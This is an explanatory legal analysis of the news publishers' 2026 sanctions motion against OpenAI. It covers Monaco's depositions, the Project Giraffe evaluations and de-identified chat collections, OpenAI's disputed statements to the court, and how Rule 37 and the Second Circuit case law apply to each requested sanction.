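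Wang read the transcript and watched the video. She counted at least 18 answers in which Monaco said he did not know or could not answer "offhand", and more than 40 uses of "don't know". OpenAI's lawyer, identified in the order as Mr. Gratz, objected more than 200 times. Wang found that Monaco "was not properly or sufficiently prepared", and that the objections and his answers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She thought his answers became more evasive as the objections continued.

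These findings are the firmest part of the publishers' case about Giraffe because a judge made them, but they do not establish that OpenAI planned to hide the project. Wang wrote that she could not tell whether the cause was too little preparation, the wrong kind of preparation, a misunderstanding of the rule, or some combination. The publishers overstate slightly when they write that she found Monaco had been "wrongly precluded from answering relevant questions". In the exchanges she quoted, he answered after the objections but gave very little information.

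### The order of March 2026

Three days after the January deposition, the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI produce its Giraffe evaluations and the 78 million conversations. Moreno (2026) reported in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit* that Wang ordered the company on 11 February to answer questions about the project. OpenAI wrote to her the next day and continued to oppose handing over the conversations.

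Wang ruled for the publishers on 9 March. She told OpenAI to produce both collections and to agree with the plaintiffs on a way to de-identify them, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), which quotes the order. She also found for the first time that Monaco had come unprepared, and put off deciding on sanctions. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the two sides were to settle the details, including protections for users, in a confidential conference that Friday.

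The publishers write that OpenAI had no good privacy reason to withhold the conversations because it had already de-identified them. But Wang's order told the parties to agree on how to de-identify them, which suggests that she thought more work was needed. A company might reasonably want stricter redaction before giving chats to outside lawyers than before letting its own engineers use them. The earlier work should still have reduced the time and cost of any further de-identification.

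### The second deposition

On 7 April, Wang gave her full reasons for the finding about Monaco. The publishers had wanted another six hours with him, and OpenAI had agreed to three and a half. Wang accepted the shorter time but said she might add the other two and a half hours, at OpenAI's expense, if that was not enough. She expected the new session to fix the problems with the first, and deferred sanctions until it was over. The possible sanctions she mentioned were a financial penalty and a recommendation that the court treat certain answers as admissions by OpenAI.

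Monaco testified again the next day. The publishers call his testimony "stunning". According to their paraphrase, he confirmed that OpenAI could search output logs and had compiled the two de-identified collections. They also say their questions revealed further Giraffe evaluations, which OpenAI produced after fact discovery closed.

In January, Monaco could not say whether the filter included the publishers' content. If the paraphrase of his April testimony is accurate, OpenAI had information about its searches for their work that a better-prepared witness could have given in January, which supports Wang's criticism of that session. The April testimony does not settle whether OpenAI's earlier statements to the court were false, because those statements were about several different abilities.

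### OpenAI's statements and the testimony

The public copy of the memorandum blacks out the testimony in its opening comparison, so the assessments below rely on the publishers' unredacted descriptions of what Monaco said. They leave out OpenAI's September 2024 statement that it had no tools to search its training data "efficiently".

| Date | OpenAI's statement | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | It lacked "preexisting technological functionality" to preserve only chats that referred to the publishers' content | Arguably true on a narrow reading |
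| 19 March 2025 | It had no "existing tool or mechanism" that could search for the publishers' intellectual property | Contradicted, if the paraphrase is accurate |
| 31 March 2025 | A tool to identify and preserve relevant chats would take at least several months to develop, if it was possible | Impossible to assess |
| 23 May 2025 | Its "current infrastructure" had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content | Contradicted, if the paraphrase is accurate |
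| 23 June 2025 | The publishers were "mistaken" to think a Giraffe dataset contained a regurgitation analysis of real chats | Arguably true on a narrow reading |
| 4 August 2025 | A 20 million sample was "far larger" than anything Monaco had de-identified with a particular tool | Arguably true on a narrow reading |
| February 2026 | It could not search "all its outputs for any training data" | Arguably true on a narrow reading |
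| 12 February 2026 | It had not searched the 78 million conversations, with the rest of the description blacked out | Impossible to assess |

In January 2025, the publishers wanted OpenAI to pick out relevant chats before it deleted them. Tools for testing a fixed collection of old chats can't do that until engineers connect them to the system that handles new ones. A search for copied text would also miss chats that only mention an article. OpenAI's statement was therefore defensible, but it may have left out a useful option. The company had figures on filter hits, some of which Monaco reviewed before his deposition. If the filter could count matches in live chats, engineers might have been able to make it flag those chats for preservation too.

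The publishers write that OpenAI had tools to search both training data and ChatGPT conversations for their content. If so, the letter of 19 March 2025 was false in any ordinary sense. OpenAI might answer that its tools covered only some of the publishers' articles, but then it would naturally have written that it had a tool with limited coverage.

Whether the 31 March letter's forecast of several months was fair depends on how much work OpenAI needed to do to adapt the Giraffe tools for preservation, and no testimony about that is public. OpenAI was able to search recent chats after Wang asked for a comparison of deleted and retained conversations, but that does not show how long it would have needed to build a permanent system for all its chats.

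The May 2025 statement is the most serious because Monaco made it under oath and had helped write Giraffe's code. In their opening comparison, the publishers set it against 17 lines of the April transcript, all blacked out. Elsewhere they cite the same lines as evidence that OpenAI could do something with "large datasets, such as the more than 80 million output logs", but the words describing what it could do are also blacked out. That passage and the publishers' statement that the Giraffe tools searched large sets of conversations together contradict Monaco's declaration.

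OpenAI's best defence is that Monaco was discussing a search of the whole archive. The 78 million conversations are only about 0.13% of the 60 billion records OpenAI said it had, and "current infrastructure" could mean permanent systems rather than code written for one project. But Monaco also estimated how long it would take to build a proof of concept, a rough first version that shows an idea can work. If OpenAI had already searched tens of millions of chats for copied text, it had something very close to a proof of concept.

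The publishers knew about one search before Monaco signed that declaration. On 29 January 2025 another OpenAI representative, Trinh, testified about a search of the API logs for the examples attached to the Times's complaint. That testimony weakens the publishers' claim that OpenAI concealed every search of its logs until April 2026, but it doesn't help OpenAI much with Giraffe, a far larger effort.

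By June 2025, the publishers were asking for a particular Giraffe dataset, which they later identified as the collection of 78 million chats. They asked OpenAI what it had used the dataset for, and its lawyer replied that their belief about a "regurgitation analysis" was mistaken. That was a poor answer to a question about how OpenAI had used the data, though it could be literally true, because a collection of chats is not an analysis of them. Two days later, Wang told the parties to keep talking and to give OpenAI time to investigate its datasets.

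Monaco's August 2025 comparison concerned datasets that he had personally scrubbed with one tool, which OpenAI called an API. OpenAI had a de-identified collection nearly four times as large, but his comparison could still be true if a colleague had prepared that collection or if it had been prepared with different software. The public copy cuts off the publishers' description of his later testimony on this point. In November 2025 OpenAI again told the court that de-identification was "technically complicated", especially for 20 million records. Neither statement is necessarily false, but a judge deciding how large a sample to order would have wanted to know about the 78 million records already de-identified.

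The February 2026 statement that OpenAI couldn't search all its outputs for any of its training data made the publishers' request sound harder than it was. The statement is plausible, since that search would mean comparing tens of billions of chats with hundreds of terabytes of text. But the publishers wanted to find only copies of their own articles, which is a much smaller job.

OpenAI's letter of 12 February could matter more. The publishers write that in the letter, OpenAI denied having searched the 78 million conversations, but the next words, which might limit the denial to a certain kind of search, are blacked out in the public copy. The testimony the publishers cite against the denial is also blacked out. The letter was false if OpenAI denied any search for the publishers' content and Monaco later described one, but the public can't confirm either.

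### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI told Wang in February 2026 that the Giraffe evaluations were "trying to answer a different question" from the publishers', although it admitted the two were closely related. This is plausible, because an engineer improving a filter may want to know how often a model repeats any text in a reference collection, while the publishers want to know how often users received their articles. A Bloom filter could count matches without identifying any newspaper.

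Evidence can be relevant even if it doesn't answer a party's exact question. In November 2024 the Times asked for documents about OpenAI's ability to identify and monitor chats that contained copyrighted content. Project Giraffe fits that request closely, whatever its engineers were trying to find out.

OpenAI also argued that the collections were not new evidence. It said they came from "the same universe of conversation data" as the 20 million sample, and that everything in them was also logged in the sample's source. It called them "non-representative", which is a fair criticism of collections with no grounding.

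The collections still add to the sample despite their common source, because they contain far more chats from ChatGPT's early period. They might also include conversations that users later deleted, if OpenAI deleted the originals but not the copies. And since OpenAI had already taken these chats out of the main logs, it had already done much of the work for them that it gave as a reason for a smaller sample.

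After Monaco's second deposition, the publishers asked OpenAI on 14 May 2026 whether a dataset named in the evaluations was the collection of 78 million chats. OpenAI confirmed four days later that it was, and said the dataset had been available since April 2025 on the virtual machine where the publishers inspected training data.

The publishers reply that this "makes no sense". They argue that OpenAI either put the dataset there by accident and did not realise it, or knew it was there and hid that from them and the court for "nearly two years". That length of time is exaggerated, since April 2025 to May 2026 is about 13 months. The publishers' experts also had access to the machine during that time, so OpenAI can fairly ask why they did not find the dataset themselves. But the machine held hundreds of terabytes, so having access did not mean the experts knew what each file contained.

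OpenAI's answer conflicts with its position in February 2026, when it told Wang that producing the conversations would be "massively burdensome" and objected on privacy grounds. If the publishers could already inspect the conversations, the burden was much smaller than OpenAI claimed, and withholding them could not keep them private from the publishers. OpenAI's lawyers may not have known what its engineers had put on the machine, in which case the conflict came from carelessness rather than deceit. But the publishers had asked for the dataset by name on 4 June 2025, and OpenAI had nine months before Wang's order to find out where it was.

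## The five sanctions requested and the legal test for each

The penalties the court can impose depend partly on OpenAI's intent, because US law allows some sanctions for negligence but reserves others for a party that meant to deprive its opponent of evidence. In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions*, the publishers ask for five sanctions, mainly under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which deals with failures in discovery.

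| Request | Rules the publishers cite | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI may not use the 20 million sample for any purpose | 37(b), 37(e)(1) | OpenAI broke an order, or carelessly lost conversations and so harmed the publishers' case |
| 2. The court finds that ChatGPT's logs include, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" grounding on and regurgitation of the publishers' work | 37(b), (c), (d), (e)(1), or else (e)(2) | A broken order or a failure to disclose, or intentional destruction if the finding rests on lost conversations |
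| 3. OpenAI may not argue the opposite | The same | The same |
| 4. The judge tells the jury about these findings and that they are binding | The same, with (e)(2) for an instruction about deletion | Whatever the findings require |
| 5. OpenAI pays lawyers' fees, experts' fees and costs | 37(b)(2)(C), 37(d)(3) | OpenAI's failures caused the expense and had no substantial justification |

The publishers also cite the court's inherent authority, its power to manage its own cases, for every request. They do not ask for a default judgment or an order striking out OpenAI's fair use defence, which are among the heaviest penalties in Rule 37. They also do not ask the court to hold OpenAI in contempt, although they did in their earlier letter to Judge Wang, which MediaPost reported.

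### Four kinds of discovery failure

Suppose passengers sue the ferry company from the earlier example over its engine faults. Each part of Rule 37 that the publishers cite would cover a different failure by the company:

- Rule 37(b): A judge orders the company to hand over its repair records, and it disobeys.
- Rule 37(c): The company gives an incomplete answer about its records and never corrects it.
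- Rule 37(d): The company sends no reply to written questions, or its witness does not appear.
- Rule 37(e): The company erases engine data that it had a duty to keep.

The first three parts share most of their penalties. A judge can treat a fact as proved, bar evidence or arguments, or in extreme cases decide the suit against the party at fault. Rule 37(e) has its own list of penalties, and the harshest require proof of intent.

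The choice between Rule 37(b) and Rule 37(e) could therefore decide parts of the motion. If OpenAI lost a conversation before any order protected it, the publishers have to use Rule 37(e). If losing it violated an order, they can try Rule 37(b), which does not require intent. They cite *In re Keurig*, a 2022 ruling from the same district, to argue that ordinary negligence can be enough under Rule 37(b). They also cite *Cine Forty-Second Street Theatre v. Allied Artists* (1979), in which the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Stein, held that courts can impose even the most severe sanctions on a party that disobeys a discovery order through gross negligence.

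OpenAI can answer that Rule 37(e) was written for lost electronic data, and that its intent requirement would mean little if a party could avoid it by citing a court order. That argument is much stronger against a finding that the lost chats contained copied articles than against a limit on how OpenAI uses the sample.

### Barring OpenAI from using the sample

OpenAI relies on the sample of 20 million chats to show that regurgitation is rare. It counted 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, which describes the 4 September 2026 summary judgment motions.

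The publishers want to keep using the sample themselves. They say they would use it only for purposes such as showing how OpenAI's products work and use their articles, and would not call it representative. They say they need it because OpenAI told them in March 2025 that it had no documents explaining all the fields in its logs.

A one-sided ban is normal because Rule 37(b) restricts only the party that disobeyed, but in this case it could mislead a jury. If the publishers showed jurors a copied article from the sample, OpenAI could not reply that it had found only 24 copied articles in 20 million chats.

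The publishers say OpenAI broke two orders. One is the preservation order of 13 May 2025, which Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* says was in force until October. Rule 37(b) can therefore cover about five months of deletions, not the "billions" of chats the publishers count from the start of the suit. Their best evidence is that some of the chats they had chosen for the sample disappeared. But OpenAI delivered the sample in December, and losing a chat after the order ended on 9 October would not have violated it.

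OpenAI could also argue that Rule 37(b) covers only orders "to provide or permit discovery", while this order required it to keep data. Judges tend to read that phrase broadly, so this argument is probably not its best defence.

The other order, dated 7 November 2025, required OpenAI to produce the sample. OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and filed objections with Stein, as the rules allow, and it delivered the sample after Wang refused to suspend the order, so its conduct is hard to call defiance. The publishers have a stronger argument about the 19 billion redactions, because making evidence unsearchable is not really obeying an order to produce it. But OpenAI fixed much of that problem within a week of Wang complaining about it.

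### The factors in *Agiwal* and *Patterson*

Disobeying a court order does not automatically lead to a ban. Under *Agiwal v. Mid Island Mortgage* (2009), courts in the Second Circuit consider, among other things, why the party disobeyed, whether a lighter sanction would work, how long the disobedience lasted and whether the court had warned the party. The publishers say all four of these factors favour them.

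The publishers argue that OpenAI acted wilfully because, by their account of Monaco's testimony, it considered obeying the preservation order and decided not to. The testimony is redacted, and it has to be reconciled with Wang's remark in May 2025 that OpenAI had begun to comply. If Monaco did testify that OpenAI took no steps, this factor strongly favours the publishers.

The publishers say OpenAI disobeyed court orders for two years, the entire discovery period. That is too long, because OpenAI couldn't have disobeyed an order before it was issued. The preservation order was in force for about five months, and OpenAI took 76 days to deliver a usable version of the sample after being ordered to produce it.

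The publishers argue that a sophisticated company worth a trillion dollars should not have needed warnings, and that Wang had repeatedly raised the possibility of sanctions anyway. The second argument is better because Wang scheduled a conference on possible spoliation motions on the day of the preservation order, so OpenAI knew that its deletions could lead to penalties. OpenAI still received less warning than the plaintiff in *Agiwal*, where the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit after the plaintiff had ignored repeated warnings.

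The publishers have the most trouble showing that no milder sanction would work. They are right that money cannot restore lost chats or months of discovery. But the court could let OpenAI use the sample and forbid it to call the sample representative, or let both sides tell the jury what the sample lacks. The publishers' brief explains why fees alone would not be enough but does not discuss these options.

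*Patterson v. Balsamico* (2006) sets out another four factors: the party's explanation, the importance of the evidence, the harm to the other side, and whether delaying the case could repair that harm. The Second Circuit used them to decide whether a defendant could call witnesses he had disclosed too late. They do not easily apply to a sample that the publishers have held since December 2025.

The publishers' use of the factors is awkward too. One factor is harm to the party facing the late evidence, but the publishers argue instead that OpenAI would lose only the benefit of its own manipulation. They also don't mention that the ban would be harsher the more important the evidence is to OpenAI. Their argument about delay is more persuasive, because an extension would not restore the chats that OpenAI has purged.

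### *Channel One Russia v. Infomir*

The publishers' main precedent for the ban is *Channel One Russia Worldwide v. Infomir*, which the same federal court decided in 2019. Russian television broadcasters had sued over the alleged interception and rebroadcasting of their programmes to viewers in the United States. A paralegal swore that a set-top box, connected to a web domain associated with the defendants, had received an unauthorised Channel One stream. The evidence was a packet capture (PCAP), a file that records data passing over a network.

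According to the publishers' summary, the broadcasters failed to produce the file for more than two years, despite document requests, a subpoena and several court orders. They finally handed it over when facing sanctions. The court barred them from using the file or the paralegal's affidavit, and affirmed that decision in March 2020.

In both cases, a party made it hard for its opponent to test evidence and then wanted to rely on that evidence. The publishers argue that OpenAI behaved worse because the broadcasters eventually produced the file, while OpenAI cannot produce the lost chats.

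In *Channel One*, the broadcasters withheld the file they wanted to use for years, while OpenAI produced a usable version of its sample within eleven weeks of Wang's order. The proposed ban would also cover the whole sample, although the missing chats make up a little under 9% of it. Nor does *Channel One* support the publishers' second and third requests, because by the publishers' own account the court there only excluded evidence and did not declare the other side's version of the facts to be true.

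*Medcenter Holdings v. WebMD* (2024), which the publishers also cite, has a similar limit. The court barred a publisher from offering evidence that relied on or came from data it had lost, but OpenAI's count of 24 comes from chats that still exist.

### Lost conversations under Rule 37(e)

The current version of Rule 37(e) dates from 2015. A court can impose a penalty under it only if the party had a duty to keep the information, the party did not take reasonable steps to do so, the information was lost as a result, and it cannot be restored or replaced.

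The duty to preserve evidence is the easiest condition for the publishers to meet. Under *Fujitsu v. Federal Express* (2001), the duty begins when a party has notice that evidence is relevant to a lawsuit, which for OpenAI was 27 December 2023 at the latest. How much OpenAI had to keep is harder to settle, because Wang refused in January 2025 to order "wholesale preservation".

Steps can be reasonable without being perfect. The committee that drafted the 2015 rule explained in its official note that courts should consider proportionality and the party's resources. OpenAI can point to the tens of billions of chats it kept and to its early letter describing its deletion policy. The publishers quote *Skyline Steel v. PilePro* (2015), which requires a party to take active steps against accidental loss. OpenAI has great technical resources and could have set aside a random portion of the chats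 due for deletion in 2024 at modest cost, though the publishers could also have proposed this.

The publishers try to stretch Rule 37(e), which applies only to lost information. Their brief covers chats that OpenAI "delayed production of, deleted, or otherwise rendered unavailable", including the compressed archive. The compressed chats still exist, and OpenAI retrieved 20 million of them. They may support a complaint about obstruction, but Rule 37(e) could apply only to the purged consumer chats, the purged API logs and the chats missing from the sample.

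Whether anything can replace the lost records depends on what the publishers want to prove. No other record can show that ChatGPT gave a particular user a particular article. The surviving chats may be a good substitute for estimating how often copying happens, if they resemble the lost ones. OpenAI ran a comparison in 2025 to test this, but the result is redacted. Almost no API logs survive from before the preservation order, so there is hardly any substitute for the lost ones.

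If these four conditions hold, the court can act on either of two further findings. The first is prejudice, meaning harm to the other side's case, which allows measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The publishers cite *Karsch v. Blink Health* (2019), which held that a party need not prove the lost data contained conclusive evidence, only that the existing evidence plausibly suggests the data could have helped. The publishers can probably meet that standard because ChatGPT has reproduced their articles before.

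The harm from replacing the chats may have been small. If the roughly 1.7 million replaced chats contained verbatim copies at the rate OpenAI found in the sample, they would have held about two such copies. The billions of purged chats outside the sample could have held many more, but banning the sample would do little to make up for their loss.

The other finding is intent to deprive the opponent of the information. If the court finds this intent, it may presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case. The publishers do not need to show prejudice separately, because the rule's drafters thought that someone who destroys evidence on purpose probably expects it to be harmful.

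### Proving intent

In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), the Second Circuit held that a party must prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that intent is more likely than not. This helps the publishers, because some judges had required clear and convincing proof. But the court also confirmed that even gross negligence is no longer enough for these penalties.

The publishers argue that OpenAI knew it had tools that could search chats, told the court that it did not have them, and kept deleting chats in the meantime. They infer from this that OpenAI wanted the evidence gone.

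The publishers offer three pieces of evidence that OpenAI could search: the Giraffe tests, the search of API logs for the examples in the Times's complaint, and the comparison of deleted and retained chats. The comparison is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew earlier, because Wang called for it only in May 2025. The publishers also write that they asked for monthly searches "at the beginning of this case", but the request they describe dates from January 2025, more than a year after the Times sued.

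The larger difficulty is that hiding a search tool is different from destroying evidence. A company might deny having a tool to avoid the cost of using it, but delete chats because its users asked it to. OpenAI had deleted chats in the same way before the lawsuit, and it told the Times about the practice in early 2024. This makes ordinary business practice a credible explanation for most of the deletions.

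Two of the rulings the publishers cite treat such explanations differently. In *CBF Indústria de Gusa v. AMCI Holdings* (2021), the court inferred intent where only bad faith could credibly explain the loss. OpenAI would probably win under that standard, at least for deletions before May 2025. But Stein himself wrote in *Fashion Exchange v. Hybrid Promotions* (2021) that a court may infer intent from a failure to preserve documents even if the party has a credible explanation, which allows him to draw that inference but doesn't require it.

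Deletions after 13 May 2025 are the publishers' best chance of proving intent. By then OpenAI had read an explicit order, and privacy was no longer an excuse because Wang had considered it and ruled. If Monaco testified that the company thought about complying and chose not to, a court could reasonably find that it acted deliberately. But the rule requires an intent to hide evidence, and OpenAI could still say that it only wanted to avoid the engineering work.

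### Treating the copying as proved

The second and third requests are the most far-reaching. The publishers ask the court to find that ChatGPT's logs show "substantial and systematic" copying and to bar OpenAI from disputing that finding.

Courts sometimes treat facts as proved because a party withheld evidence of them. The leading case is *Insurance Corporation of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982), which the publishers do not cite. Foreign insurers argued that a US court had no power over them, then repeatedly disobeyed orders to hand over documents on that question. The trial court treated its power over them as established, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision. The Court reasoned that when a party refuses to produce evidence, a court may infer that the evidence would damage that party's case. It also required the sanction to be just and to relate specifically to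 the claim at issue in the discovery order.

The publishers' request relates closely enough to the evidence in dispute, but the inference is harder to draw here because the insurers never produced the documents, while OpenAI eventually produced the sample, the Giraffe conversations and further Giraffe evaluations. The publishers can now count copied articles in more than 80 million chats and show the results to the jury. They still lack the purged chats, and they received much of the rest too late to question witnesses about it.

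Rule 37(c) is probably the publishers' best route to this sanction. The related Rule 26(e) requires a party to correct an earlier answer once it learns it is materially incomplete or wrong, unless the other side already has the information. The Times had asked for logs "reflecting or analyzing" user sessions related to its content, and for OpenAI to identify any such documents and their location. The Giraffe evaluations seem to fit these requests. OpenAI might answer that some of the evaluations were privileged, and that the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025.

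Rule 37(c) also lets judges take milder steps, such as making the party at fault pay expenses or telling the jury that it failed to disclose the evidence. A judge who thought OpenAI had wrongly withheld the Giraffe evaluations could do both without deciding how much copying took place.

The publishers' argument under Rule 37(d) is weaker. For document requests and written questions, the rule applies only when a party serves no answers, objections or written response, and OpenAI did respond, if incompletely. The rule also covers a company witness who does not appear, and some courts treat a badly prepared witness the same way. That could justify penalties for Monaco's first deposition, but a finding of systematic copying would be a very severe penalty for one badly prepared witness, especially since he testified again.

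The publishers also argue that OpenAI broke Wang's orders to "meet and confer", meaning to negotiate in good faith. Lawyers negotiate under such orders in nearly every large case. If a misleading answer in those talks were enough to establish the other side's factual claims, there would be many more disputes over sanctions. The argument is persuasive only if OpenAI's lawyers knew that what they told the publishers was false.

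For lost chats, Rule 37(e) creates two further problems for the publishers. They say the milder part of the rule, (e)(1), allows a court to treat facts as established, but the drafters' note warns judges not to use that part to reach results that require proof of intent. The note allows a court to exclude a specific piece of evidence, which helps the publishers with their first request. But it describes an order barring all evidence for a party's central claim or defence as an example of overreach, and forbidding OpenAI to deny systematic copying comes close to that.

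Even if the publishers proved intent, that would not justify the whole finding they want. Rule 37(e)(2) lets a court presume only that "the lost information" was unfavourable, but the publishers want a finding about ChatGPT's output logs in general, including tens of billions of chats that still exist.

### What the judge would tell the jury

The fourth request depends on the finding sought in the second. If the court makes that finding, it will have to tell jurors that they must accept it. Without the finding, little of the fourth request, as the publishers list it, would still apply.

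Later in the brief, the publishers make a different request, for a jury instruction that OpenAI deleted billions of output logs. They present it as a sanction for intentional destruction, though it may not require proof of intent. Under the drafters' note, a court that has found only prejudice may let the parties present evidence about the loss and give the jury instructions to help it weigh that evidence.

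The legal test for a jury instruction would depend on its wording. A judge could tell jurors that OpenAI deleted some chats and that they may consider this along with the other evidence. She could instead tell them that they may, or must, presume the chats were unfavourable to OpenAI, but Rule 37(e)(2) requires intent for either of those instructions. The first, neutral version is the publishers' most realistic hope, and it would have to be accurate. A statement that OpenAI deleted "billions" of chats could mislead jurors if it left out that users had asked for many of the deletions.

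### Lawyers' fees

The publishers are most likely to win at least some money. Under Rule 37(b) and (d), a court that finds a violation must award the reasonable expenses the violation caused, unless the conduct was "substantially justified" or an award would be unjust. Under *Klein v. Torrey Point* (2013), conduct is substantially justified if reasonable people could differ about it. The party at fault has to prove its justification.

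The claim has four parts, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Expense | In the publishers' favour | Against them |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the training data in the sandbox | OpenAI produced results of its own searches nine months after the September 2024 hearing | Those results may not have covered all their articles |
| Questioning Monaco again | Wang found that he came unprepared | Part of the second session covered new ground |
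| Motions about logs and Giraffe datasets | Several sought evidence that OpenAI later produced | They did not win all of them |
| Negotiating the sample | OpenAI did not mention its existing Giraffe collections | They might have needed a sample anyway |

The claim about the second deposition is the easiest to support because it rests on a judge's finding. Wang wrote in her order that Monaco had failed to answer "even the simplest questions", the New York Daily News reported. According to *Eid v. KLM* (2015), a ruling from the same district, courts treat an unprepared company witness as one who failed to appear, which falls under Rule 37(d). Wang had already warned OpenAI that a financial penalty was possible.

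The motions the publishers name include their motion of 13 January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve its logs. Wang refused wholesale preservation nine days later, so OpenAI can fairly say that reasonable people differed about that demand. The publishers' motion of June 2025 for the Giraffe datasets ended with an instruction to keep talking. Their list omits the motion of January 2026 that won them the 78 million conversations. They could also have sought fees for that motion under Rule 37(a), which generally makes the losing side pay for a successful motion to compel, but they do not cite that part of the rule.

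The publishers give no total. They write of "hundreds of hours" of work in one place and "hundreds, if not thousands" in another. They would have to document the hours and, if the award rests on the court's inherent authority, connect each one to misconduct. In *Goodyear Tire v. Haeger* (2017), Goodyear had concealed test results for years in a lawsuit over a tyre failure. The Supreme Court overturned a $2.7 million award because the trial judge had not limited it to fees that Goodyear's opponents would not have incurred without the misconduct. By that standard, the publishers could not charge OpenAI for the whole sandbox inspection if they would have inspected some of the data anyway.

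The publishers seek sanctions only against OpenAI, though they allege that at least one of its outside lawyers knew about the company's searches. Rule 37(b) also lets a court order lawyers who advised a disobedient party to pay.

### Whether the court can go beyond Rule 37

As a fallback, the publishers invoke the court's inherent authority. They quote *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), in which the Supreme Court said judges can use this authority even when a procedural rule covers the same conduct.

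Since 2015, Rule 37(e) has required courts to make specific findings before they impose certain measures for lost electronic data. According to the drafters' note, courts therefore can't rely on inherent authority instead. The note also rejects the part of the Second Circuit's decision in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002) that allowed an adverse inference for negligence. The publishers cite the decision in support of fees, which is safer because the note doesn't reject the rest of it. But they cannot use inherent authority to get a presumption about deleted chats without proving intent.

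Courts give considerable weight to the committee notes that explain a rule, but the notes do not bind judges as the rule does. Some judges have also recognized an inherent authority to impose sanctions outside Rule 37(e). In *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* (2016), a magistrate judge in the same district wrote that a court could use this authority to sanction a party that tampered with emails in bad faith, even if Rule 37(e) did not apply.

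This power applies more readily to false statements to a judge than to lost data. The publishers write that nothing in Rule 37 addresses a party that misleads a court to the extent they allege here. If they can prove it, the court could punish OpenAI for the statements themselves. They would need clear evidence of bad faith, which is a high standard in the Second Circuit. OpenAI's careful wording makes bad faith harder to prove. A lawyer who says that a company lacks tools to search "efficiently" may be hiding something, but the statement could also be true.

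### OpenAI's opposition of August 2026

OpenAI filed its opposition on 13 August 2026. Mealey's gives the date as 14 August, but MLex had published a summary of the filing by the evening of the 13th, New York time. The public summaries describe four lines of defence but omit the detailed argument behind them.

The charge that the publishers are trying to "rewrite history" is partly fair. They overstate the number of replaced chats and the length of the concealment, and they present the API search as a 2026 discovery, although an OpenAI witness testified about it in January 2025. But Wang's findings about Monaco's first deposition are also part of the record, and she wrote them before the publishers filed the motion.

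OpenAI's objection that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case" fits the second and third requests well, since granting them would mean the publishers no longer have to prove how much ChatGPT copies. The law allows that outcome when one side has made proof impossible, so the objection depends on how much the publishers can still prove with the evidence they have. It has little bearing on the request for fees, because awarding them would not decide any disputed fact about copying.

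OpenAI also defended the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent on its discovery productions. That effort could persuade a judge that OpenAI took discovery seriously, and it may bear on whether its steps to preserve evidence were reasonable, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI already had search results.

OpenAI's remaining defence is that the publishers based the motion on routine practices in a heavily litigated case. This is true of much of the dispute, since companies compress old data, and lawyers object to requests, negotiate smaller samples and appeal orders they dislike. But "routine" is a poor description of deleting chats that a court order covered, if OpenAI did so, or of sending a witness who had prepared for two to five hours on three topics.

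### Which judge will decide, and when

Wang has taken up the motion. She told the two sides to propose a timetable for the remaining briefs by 17 July 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). She had put off the question of sanctions twice, in March and April.

Wang's decision may not be final. As a magistrate judge, she can decide ordinary discovery sanctions, such as fees, and Stein, the district judge, would review them as deferentially as he reviewed her orders on the sample. But she can only recommend a sanction that would effectively decide a claim or defence, and Stein would consider it afresh if a party objected. The finding of systematic copying might be such a sanction. In April, Wang said she could recommend treating some of OpenAI's answers as admissions. Stein would also give any jury instructions, since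 he would preside at the trial.

If Stein reviews the fees and the ban on the sample at all, he will therefore probably do so in a way that favours Wang's decision. OpenAI would have a better chance of persuading him to reject the requested finding.

Searches up to 5 December 2026 found no reply brief, hearing or ruling on the motion. The case blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World had no post about a sanctions ruling among its latest entries in mid-October, when it was covering the summary judgment briefs. OpenAI's own account of the case listed no such ruling as of 25 November. That account mostly records the company's victories, so it would probably include a decision refusing sanctions, but the lack of an entry is weaker evidence that Wang hasn't granted any.

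## What the sanctions would change in the copyright case

On 4 September 2026, eight weeks after filing the sanctions motion, the publishers asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where no material fact is in real dispute. Their request against OpenAI is about training, including how the company acquired the articles. PPC Land reported that they pressed their claims about grounding and copied answers only against Microsoft, and told Stein that those claims were not ripe against OpenAI until the court had ruled on sanctions. The penalties would therefore affect the delayed claims against OpenAI more than the ones the publishers have asked Stein to decide now.

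### What each side asks Stein to decide

OpenAI and Microsoft filed their own motions the same day. OpenAI asks Stein, in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), to hold that training on the publishers' articles was fair use. It asks him to rule the same way on Browse, its feature that fetches web pages, or else to find that the publishers had implicitly licensed the fetching. It also asks him to reject the claim that it illegally removed copyright information from articles. Microsoft seeks judgment on every claim the Times and the Daily News group have brought against it.

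The publishers want Stein to find the defendants liable, reject their fair use defence and decide three elements of the copyright-information claim. They also want him to rule that statutory damages run per article rather than per newspaper issue. US law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work. The Times alone asserts 6,030,928 articles from 1928 to 2024, so its minimum would be about $4.5 billion if each article counted as one work, but about $26 million if each day's paper did, since there were roughly 35,000 issues. Both totals assume that the Times wins on every article, and OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of millions of the publishers' articles.

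Together the publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, down from the nearly 20 million that OpenAI counted in late 2024. OpenAI says the publishers' experts contend that it used only 6.3 million of them in training, and it argues that no evidence shows it copied the other 4.5 million. None of the requested sanctions would establish that it did, because the findings the publishers want concern ChatGPT's logs.

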